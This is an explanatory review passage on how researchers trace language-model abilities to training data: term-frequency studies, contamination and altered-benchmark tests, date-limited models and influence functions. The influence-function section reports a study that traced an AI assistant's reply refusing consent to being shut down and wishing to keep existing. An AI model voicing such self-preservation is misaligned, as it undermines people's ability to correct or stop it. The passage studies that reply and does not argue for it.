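### Common numbers and well-known facts

Counting relevant text for many questions makes the investigator less dependent on any one match. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They gave three open models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the models' 800-gigabyte training corpus. The largest model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, got 36 per cent of the multiplications right with two solved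 examples in the prompt. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number in the question was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, where it got 88 per cent right, the gap was 17 points.

Even the less common numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J was trained on many examples of each. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had properly learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. GPT-3's developers had earlier argued that their model was probably not reproducing memorized sums, because phrases of the form "NUM1 + NUM2 =" were rare in its training text. The GPT-J results weaken that argument, because accuracy correlated even with how often single numbers appeared.

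The gap between common and rare numbers disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. With eight examples in the prompt, it got 99.6 per cent right, whether the numbers were common or not. It may have learned a rule that works for any number, but accuracy this high leaves little room for a gap.

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Common numbers differ from uncommon ones in other ways. For example, round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both popular and easy to multiply by. Tokenization is another possible confounder. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites work by Singh and Strouse in which a leading model's arithmetic accuracy depended on how numbers were split into tokens.

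In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that support answers to trivia questions. A document was relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. A program that recognises people and places under their various names took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 per cent of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with around 10,000.

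The counts are rough. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, and only 33 per cent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 per cent contained some useful information, and the remaining 40 per cent contained none. Counting documents with both names still predicted accuracy better than counting mentions of one name. Among questions whose two names occurred together in fewer than five documents, the number of mentions of either name alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

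Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring people's accuracy on a second set of questions when they could read the background text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had lost many documents. This is much better evidence of a cause than the correlation, but the deletions removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps. The team did not train a control model with as much text removed at random.

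### Counting phrase pairs for four kinds of task

Names and numbers are easy to count, but no single term stands for a skill such as translation. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) developed a count that also covers translation, exam questions and school mathematics. They take solved examples of a task and pair every short phrase in the question with every short phrase in the answer. They then keep only the pairs whose two phrases are similar enough according to an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers.

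For translation, the researchers mined about 20 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They kept phrase pairs with high similarity, such as "results of the vote" and "resultados de la votación". The required similarity, out of a maximum of 1, fell from 0.85 for two-word phrases to 0.7 for five-word phrases, because longer phrases rarely match by accident. The researchers then counted the documents in the corpus that contain both phrases, and dropped any pair that never appears in the same document.

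Most of the experiments used Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues added two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, trained on three trillion tokens. They also searched the Pile for runs of 8 and 14 tokens that appeared in the tests, and found no sign of contamination, meaning test questions in the training data.

Below about 410 million parameters, the Pythia models scored close to zero on translation and trivia, no matter how many relevant pairs the corpus contained. Above that size, scores rose with the number of pairs, and rose more steeply in larger models. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models need a smaller share of relevant text before they learn from it. However, the trivia test accepts only exact answers, which can make gradual progress look like the sudden emergence of a capability.

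The link between counts and scores has the same weakness as in the older studies. The translation results compare only six languages, from Hungarian, with the fewest pairs, to French, with the most. French is also closer to English, and in the corpus of Google's PaLM the number of translation pairs correlates with the amount of monolingual text in each language. On the exam questions, accuracy dropped below 10 per cent among questions with about 150 matching pairs, although guessing would give 25 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that more of those questions involved reasoning or mathematics, so the groups with different counts evidently contained different kinds of question.

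More relevant text could help a model store answers or help it learn a method. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly the corpus itself connects two phrases:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

They then ranked the phrase pairs in the test by this number and by the probability the model gives to the answer phrase. They call the correlation between the two rankings distributional memorisation. The results differed between tasks:

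| Task | Correlation between corpus and model | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| Exam questions that need knowledge | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning | Weaker for three-word phrases | Falls |
| School mathematics | Not statistically significant | The two rankings disagree more |
| Translation | Not statistically significant | Models write more phrase pairs found in no document |

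Wang and colleagues presented these results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A 2024 workshop version had concluded more broadly that memorisation declines as models grow. In the 2025 version, this holds for exam questions but not for trivia. On trivia, larger models follow the corpus more closely and score higher. For translation, Wang and colleagues suggest that models transfer the skill from one language to another.

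The trivia result makes sense, because nobody can deduce where Dante was born. The results for the other tasks are harder to interpret, since the study defines generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation. A model that assigned probabilities at random would therefore count as generalising perfectly. The improving scores show that the larger Pythia models were not assigning probabilities at random, but a correlation can also vanish because the phrase pairs are a poor measure of what the task requires. Even if the models did learn a method for translating, the counts cannot show whether they learned it from translated sentences or from a much wider range of text.

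A smaller experiment changed the prompts instead of the data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the instructions for each test so that their phrases were either common or rare in the corpus. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 17 per cent of trivia questions correctly with the common wording and 9 per cent with the rare wording. On school mathematics, all five models scored higher with the rare wording, but the differences, from 0.1 to 1.6 points, are too small to be strong evidence.

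### Frequency inside the model

Newer studies look at what frequency does to a model before and beneath its test scores. Merullo and colleagues examined 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. Inside a model, a list of numbers represents "France" and another represents the answer, "Paris". For some kinds of fact, one simple formula takes the model from the first list to the second for nearly every country:

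answer ≈ W × subject + b

Here W is a fixed table of numbers and b is a fixed list of numbers. The researchers tested each formula by using it to change the model's internal numbers and checking whether the answer changed as intended. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occur together in the training text, and at 0.66 with mentions of the subject alone.

The formula became nearly perfect once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B's. In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether the count reached that level early or late in training. These thresholds resemble the quantization model's fixed number of examples per skill, except that they vary between models.

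*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the newest and most informative of these studies, tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France has about 211 million mentions in the OLMo-2 corpus and Brazil about 67 million, so a model that picks the country mentioned more often gets this question wrong. But across countries, the number of mentions and area have a correlation of 0.62 (on logarithmic scales), so such a model could still score better than chance without knowing any areas.

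The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with artificial sentences stating which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models picked the country whose name was more frequent. When the artificial sentences were absent or made up only 0.01 per cent of the text, the models went on to favour the name in a particular position in the question, such as the first, and never learned to choose the larger country. At 0.1 per cent, they used both shortcuts in turn and then began to choose the larger country. At 1 per cent, they skipped the position shortcut.

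When the team evened out how often each country was mentioned, the frequency shortcut weakened and the models learned the task sooner. This is causal evidence, but the topics changed along with the frequencies, because the researchers had to choose different passages to even out the counts, perhaps fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

The OLMo-2 models trained on text without the added sentences. Those with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while the 13-billion-parameter model learned after about one trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. This is an emergent capability by the usual definition. All four models used the same two shortcuts in the same order. Chan, Huang and colleagues say they cannot establish a causal role for the data at this scale because they did not train altered versions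 of the OLMo models.

### From a count to a cause

A frequency describes the whole corpus, but tracing a capability requires identifying particular documents. Kandpal and colleagues could do this for facts because removing the documents that mention both Dante and Florence removes most of what a model could learn about Dante's birthplace. But the number 24 occurs in timetables, prices, ages and addresses. Removing all such text would change far more than the model's practice with 24, so any effect on multiplication would be hard to interpret. If the worked multiplications remained, the model might also lose none of its ability to multiply.

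Influence estimates offer some support for counting phrase pairs. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 documents per test example and found that those containing both halves of a phrase pair had higher estimated influence than those containing only the answer phrase. The difference was smallest for translation, so phrase matching may be least useful for finding candidate documents when the capability is a general skill.

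These searches require access to the training text. GPT-3's is secret, so Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and scaled the numbers up. This is reasonable for common facts because questions rank very similarly by number of relevant documents across five public corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Merullo and colleagues can estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training text without having that text, based on how well their formula fits, but they need the model's internal numbers. Both methods estimate frequencies but cannot identify a document in a secret corpus.

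Models with searchable training text also tend to lack the capabilities that most need explaining. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the school mathematics problems, so Wang and colleagues could not plot the models' accuracy against phrase counts. They instead measured how closely the models' working resembled a correct solution.

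## Testing whether the answers were memorised

If a model has memorised the answer to a test question, changing the question should make it do worse. Testers can try this even when the developer keeps the training text secret. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how two kinds of change help to tell recall from reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the price of four pens at £3 each. If the tester changes the price to £5, a model that recalls the original problem may still answer £12, while a model that calculates will answer £20. If the tester only rewords the original problem, the model that calculates should still answer £12, but the model that relies on recall may not recognise the question.

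### Altered versions of known tests

Two early projects started from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. GSM1k (2024) consists of newly written problems in the same style. According to *MemoReason* (2026), GSM-Symbolic (2025) keeps each problem's template and replaces the entities in it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which small changes to popular reasoning tests substantially lowered models' scores.

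*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. Frontier models largely kept their accuracy, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. The average accuracy of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell by up to 54 per cent. These drops needn't mean that the models had memorised the problems, because some of the changes broke the text into unfamiliar tokens.

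Even a change of style can lower a score. Luo and colleagues used a language model to rewrite questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, in old-fashioned prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and a tester could easily have taken this drop for a sign of memorised answers. But accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent for TypewriterLM, which the team had trained on text from before 1914. TypewriterLM is very unlikely to have trained on HellaSwag, so the style itself must have affected the scores.

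Some testers remove the names that a model might recognise. MemoReason pairs tasks about real facts with fictitious tasks of the same structure. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI had to choose which of two scientific theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. It chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the original names and 48 per cent of the time when other words replaced them (guessing would give 50). That looks like recall, but there were only five cases, and in one of them, Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, the model was right every time without the names.

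*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores between 26 and 71 per cent for four small models on MATH, a public set of competition problems, compared with about 15 per cent for the baseline, Pythia-1.4B. All the models scored zero on a version of GSM8K that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operators. These results are good evidence that the four models had trained on text from the tests. They are weaker evidence that the models solved a substantial fraction of the problems from memory, as the paper also concludes, because a model can recognise a question and still work out the answer.

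### New competition problems

Entirely new questions avoid some of these difficulties. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on problems from mathematics competitions within hours or days of the event, before a developer could plausibly have trained on them.

They also compared scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to check whether models had an unfair advantage on older problems. One year's problems may be harder, so they used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than expected from the human results, often by 10 to 20 per cent, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40 per cent. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems developers are less likely to have included in their training data.

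Balunovic and colleagues found that reasoning models' performance on older competitions generalises well to newer ones. Memorised answers had inflated the scores on AIME 2024, but they can't explain the models' ability to solve problems published later. A new competition can also contain old material. Eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 were already online in a similar form, though these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results.

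### Questions that need the same solution

If a question is new, the model can't have stored an answer to that exact question, but its training corpus may contain other questions with essentially the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. For instance, one exercise in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The corpus of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a different program that does the same thing.

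The team searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data. An embedding model found the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a second model classified each passage as a duplicate or not. The search found duplicates for every MBPP exercise and for 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters mainly match shared strings of text, and none of those tested would have removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

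To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. They did this for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. The last column gives the score on a related test, HumanEval for MBPP and TrueDetective for MuSR.

| Test and fine-tuning material | Half used for training | Other half | Related test |
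|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP exercises raised the score by 17 points on those exercises and by only 2 on the others, as one would expect from memorisation. On MuSR, the score rose by about 20 points on both the half used for training and the other half, even when the model had trained on exact copies, so it must have learned something it could apply to new questions. Fine-tuning on passages that were similar in meaning but weren't duplicates made almost no difference.

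Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result shallow generalisation because the TrueDetective score did not improve. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that the skill was narrow. The MBPP duplicates did raise the HumanEval score by 12 points. The training material also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and some of the improvement may come from imitating its reasoning.

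In a more realistic experiment, the team fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples with four duplicates of each MuSR question in the training half. This was about the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse. A good score on a new question can therefore depend on training examples that closely resemble it. That would be direct learning, which would explain the score without any stored answer.

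### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a broader form of test preparation. Developers may add exercises to the pretraining data or choose the mixture of text that gives the best test scores. This differs from contamination because the data may contain no test questions, but it still trains the models on the kind of task in the test.

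Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and the MMLU examination questions. They divided them into models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such preparation at about that time. To compare models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − log C₀) + θN + r

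Here A is accuracy, C is the number of operations in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. C₀ is the amount of computation at which accuracy starts to improve, and α is the rate of improvement after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models.

The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The estimated advantage then fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, as expected if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

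The training data of most newer models is secret, so this explanation is an inference. To test it, the researchers trained some older models on the practice material. These models outscored the other older models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the advantage of the newer models. This gap also disappeared once all the models had been trained on the practice material.

Memorised test questions could also have favoured the newer models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and the ARC science questions. The usual method gives a model the question alone and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. With this method, newer models had no significant advantage. When the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models were ahead by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers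 should have helped with both formats. Switching MMLU from listed options to the usual method removed most of the newer models' advantage. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily gaining knowledge.

Practice also changed when the ability emerged. The researchers fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of multiple-choice questions and estimated C₀ again each time:

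| Practice questions | Computation at which MMLU scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3·10^22 operations |
| 6,400 | 5.6·10^21 operations |
| 16,000 | 1.1·10^21 operations |
| 64,000 | 5.6·10^20 operations |

Before practice, scores started to rise at about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After practice on 64,000 questions, the threshold was about 23 times lower, at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter model. A straight line against the logarithm of computation also fitted the scores much better, explaining 95 per cent of the variation, up from 63 per cent. Changing the scoring rule did not have this effect. Like Du and colleagues, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jump on MMLU remained when they used the Brier score.

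This is causal evidence that a known set of examples can make an ability appear in models that seemed too small for it. The smaller Pythia models must already have learned much of what the questions require, but lacked practice in answering them in that form. The practice questions cannot explain all the differences in performance, because larger models still did better after every model had trained on the same questions. The experiment also does not identify which pretraining documents taught the models the subject matter.

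### Problems that nobody had solved

Researchers can rule out memorised answers more convincingly by using problems whose answers nobody knew when the model's developer collected its training text. MathArena now draws its questions from recent research papers and retires each monthly edition of its final-answer test after three months. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition came from papers that had settled an open problem. The models can run calculations but have no internet access, so they cannot look up the papers.

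In about a year, the best score on MathArena's current tests rose from just under 20 per cent (GPT-5) to 80.6 per cent (GPT-6.1 Sol). If models were memorising the papers, each should do better on editions from before its release than on later ones. Dekoninck and colleagues have found almost no such difference so far.

AI models have also solved problems before any person had. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials has the same non-zero Jacobian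 determinant everywhere, another such function can reverse it. The determinant measures how the function stretches volume near each point.

The models cannot have copied these answers from earlier publications, because none contained them. They could still have learned from decades of published work on the same problems, including procedures that worked elsewhere. They may also have relied on long searches. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. However, a model could have used what it learned in training to choose promising candidates and then checked many of them.

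Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar environments behave, is harder to interpret. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored below 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Training examples can't explain the difference of about 30 points, because both setups used the same model.

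The rise to 70 per cent could reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar environments, or both. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to find out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice, but outsiders cannot easily do that here because it requires fine-tuning models whose parameters the developers keep private.

### Models that have read only old text

Other researchers build models whose training data stops at a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several such projects, including twelve English models with cut-off years between 2011 and 2022, built to make forecasts without accidentally using knowledge of the future. An earlier cut-off can exclude a whole field of knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine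 and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

Their first results are on computer programming, which is also too recent for the corpus. They gave models a few Python programs as examples in the prompt, then up to 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval. Models trained on the old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, but improved slowly with scale. Their correct answers were all either very simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

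If the old corpus contained no Python, this modest ability must come from what the model learned from other text, combined with the examples in the prompt. That would be a small case of diffuse learning. The web-trained models did much better, which suggests that most programming ability at this scale depends on modern text, probably including code. Some of the difference may come from poor transcription, which handicaps models trained on old books. In one experiment, uncorrected machine transcriptions were only 30 per cent as efficient for training as human ones. But poor transcription is unlikely to explain the whole difference in programming, because talkie performs similarly to its web-trained counterpart on basic language and number tasks.

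These conclusions depend on keeping later text out of the corpus, which is difficult. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, which came after its cut-off date. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM and four other date-limited models to explain historical events from before and after their cut-off dates. No model correctly explained more than 0.9 per cent of the later events. This may understate the leakage, because the models also failed to explain many earlier events. One version of TypewriterLM correctly explained 0.6 per cent of later events but only 20 per cent of earlier ones. If it was as likely to explain a later event that appeared in its corpus as an earlier one, up to about 3 per cent of the later events may have leaked in.

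Another check measures the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Date-limited models usually assign lower probability to descriptions of later events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, found a similar drop in other models of older text, including one whose training data contained the test text. A drop therefore doesn't prove that the cut-off worked.

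Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes in the corpus. The library catalogue sometimes lists a journal or other series under the year of its first volume, so later volumes had passed the date filter.

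## Estimating each document's influence on what a model writes

A model trained only on text from before a certain date can show that a skill does not depend on later text, but that still leaves billions of tokens of older text that could have taught it. Influence functions can narrow the search by giving each training passage a score. The score estimates how the model's output would change if that passage had been given slightly more or less weight in training.

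### The calculation in a model with one parameter

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The derivation is easiest to follow with a toy model with one parameter, θ, that only predicts the word after "The sky is".

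Suppose the corpus contains ten sentences that begin this way, eight ending in "blue" and two in "grey". The model gives "blue" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and gives "grey" the rest. Training finds the value of θ with the lowest average loss. That value is 1.39, which makes p 80 per cent, the share of "blue" in the corpus.

Now give one of the "blue" sentences a small extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

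average loss + ε · (loss on that sentence)

Setting ε to 1/10 amounts to adding a second copy of the sentence, and setting it to −1/10 amounts to deleting it.

The next step is to work out how far the extra weight moves θ. At the original minimum, the average loss is flat. The extra weight tilts it by ε·g, where g is the gradient of the loss on that sentence, meaning the rate at which that loss changes as θ increases. The new minimum lies where the average loss slopes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the average loss curves sharply, θ does not have to move far to get there. With H for the curvature,

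change in θ ≈ −ε · g / H

For a "blue" sentence, g is −(1 − p), or −0.2, and H is p(1 − p), or 0.16. A second copy should therefore raise θ by 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.16 = 0.125.

The last step is to convert the change in θ into a change in the output. The log probability of "blue" rises by 1 − p, or 0.2, per unit of θ, so the second copy should raise it by 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025. Retraining on the eleven sentences actually raises it by 0.022.

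| Change to the corpus | Estimated change in the log probability of "blue" | True change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Add a "blue" sentence | +0.025 | +0.022 |
| Remove a "blue" sentence | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| Add a "grey" sentence | −0.100 | −0.095 |
| Remove all eight "blue" sentences | −0.200 (sum of eight estimates) | Probability falls to zero |

The estimates are good for single sentences but not for groups. A "grey" sentence has four times as much influence as a "blue" one because the model already gives "blue" a high probability and another example changes it little. In the last row, the eight estimates add up to a fall in the probability of "blue" from 80 to about 65 per cent, but a model trained without those sentences would never predict "blue".

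The same calculation for a model with many parameters is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on training passage z, and f is the quantity of interest, usually the log probability of an answer. Each gradient (∇) is a list with one number per parameter. The Hessian, H, is a table with one entry for every pair of parameters, and multiplying by its inverse replaces the division by 0.16. A passage scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

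### Making the calculation affordable

The toy model had reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop training a language model before that point. Many settings of its parameters may also fit the corpus equally well, in which case H has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a modified formula from Bae and colleagues. It approximates the effect of training the finished model a little further on one passage, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its predictions on other text.

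The Hessian is also too large to store, with about 5·10^19 entries for a model with seven billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers and so needs only one smaller table for each layer.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its table would still have 10^12 entries. EK-FAC starts by assuming that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. Two tables of a million entries each can then replace the large one, with one recording how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. Because the assumption isn't quite true, EK-FAC uses these tables only to choose a million directions in which the weights can change. It then measures how much the gradients actually vary along each direction.

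In tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard method and much faster when there were several outputs to examine. The tests measured accuracy by agreement with the results of training the finished model further, because retraining from the beginning would have taken too much compute.

Even with a good approximation of the Hessian, an investigator needs the gradient of every passage to score a whole corpus. Pretraining consists mostly of computing such gradients, so scoring the corpus for one answer takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer, but this excludes passages that a text search would also miss. The other was to compress the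 gradients of many answers so that they fit in memory together, then compute each passage's gradient once and compare it with all of them. They scanned at least ten million passages this way, only a fraction of the corpus.

### More abstract influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One text they examined was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down and saying it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about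 a man struggling to survive in a desert.

The same change occurred for mathematics and programming. Influence also depended less on style and language in larger models. This suggests that searching for matching words becomes less useful as models grow, at least for tracing skills. But the assistant that wrote the replies was larger than any of the four models. The study therefore shows which passages made the replies more likely in those four models, not why the assistant wrote them.

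Influence was also spread across many passages. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight answers whose score distributions the researchers plotted. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these answers from many passages together. Some passages contributed more than others, and in the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1 per cent accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

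Even in the larger models, a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A passage that names George Washington before it mentions the first presidency should therefore do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was".

### Passages that state a fact and passages that make it more likely

Fact tracing is a simpler test of these methods. The investigator takes a fact, such as which country Carleton College is in, and looks for the training passages responsible for the model's answer. Passages that state the fact are the obvious candidates.

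TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues (2023), reduces the computation needed for the search by randomly projecting each gradient onto a much shorter list of numbers. It then estimates the curvature from how the shortened gradients vary together. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that TRAK worked poorly on a large collection. On a scale where 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always ranks first, TRAK scored 0.40 with about 300 candidates per fact, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences to search.

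Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, scales all gradients to the same length, which stops long, irrelevant passages from dominating the results. It also gives less weight to features that all the questions share, such as their wording. They used it to search the entire training corpus of an eight-billion-parameter model, which contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for new questions without processing the text again.

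The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, and with Gecko, which compares passages by meaning. For 5,415 facts, they checked whether any of each method's top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step on each of those passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

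| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average increase in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that most increase the probability of an answer therefore often do not state it. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

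Some of the passages TrackStar ranks highest are plausible grounds for a guess. For the native language of a Dutch writer, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which may have helped the model guess an Ethiopian city. Other top passages look like errors, such as one about a comics podcast for the city where Cadillac began.

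The single training step measures what the finished model would learn next, so it does not settle which passages taught the model the fact. A sentence that taught the fact early in training may have little left to add, like another "blue" sentence in the toy corpus. The test also favours TrackStar, because TrackStar's scores come from gradients of the same finished model. Chang and colleagues used this test because retraining the model was impractical.

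As models grew and trained on more text, more of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. This is compatible with Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence becomes more abstract, because a good source for a fact states it, but a skill may be learned from a passage on another subject that uses the same method.

### Facts and reasoning compared

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to test that difference directly. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled five million 512-token documents from throughout pretraining and scored each document's influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. They could not use many more questions because the gradients for all of them had to fit in memory at once.

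The factual questions asked for things such as the height of the tallest mountain, and each model got half of them right. The reasoning questions covered tasks that the models could solve at least 80 per cent of the time. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers measured influence on the working as well as the final answer.

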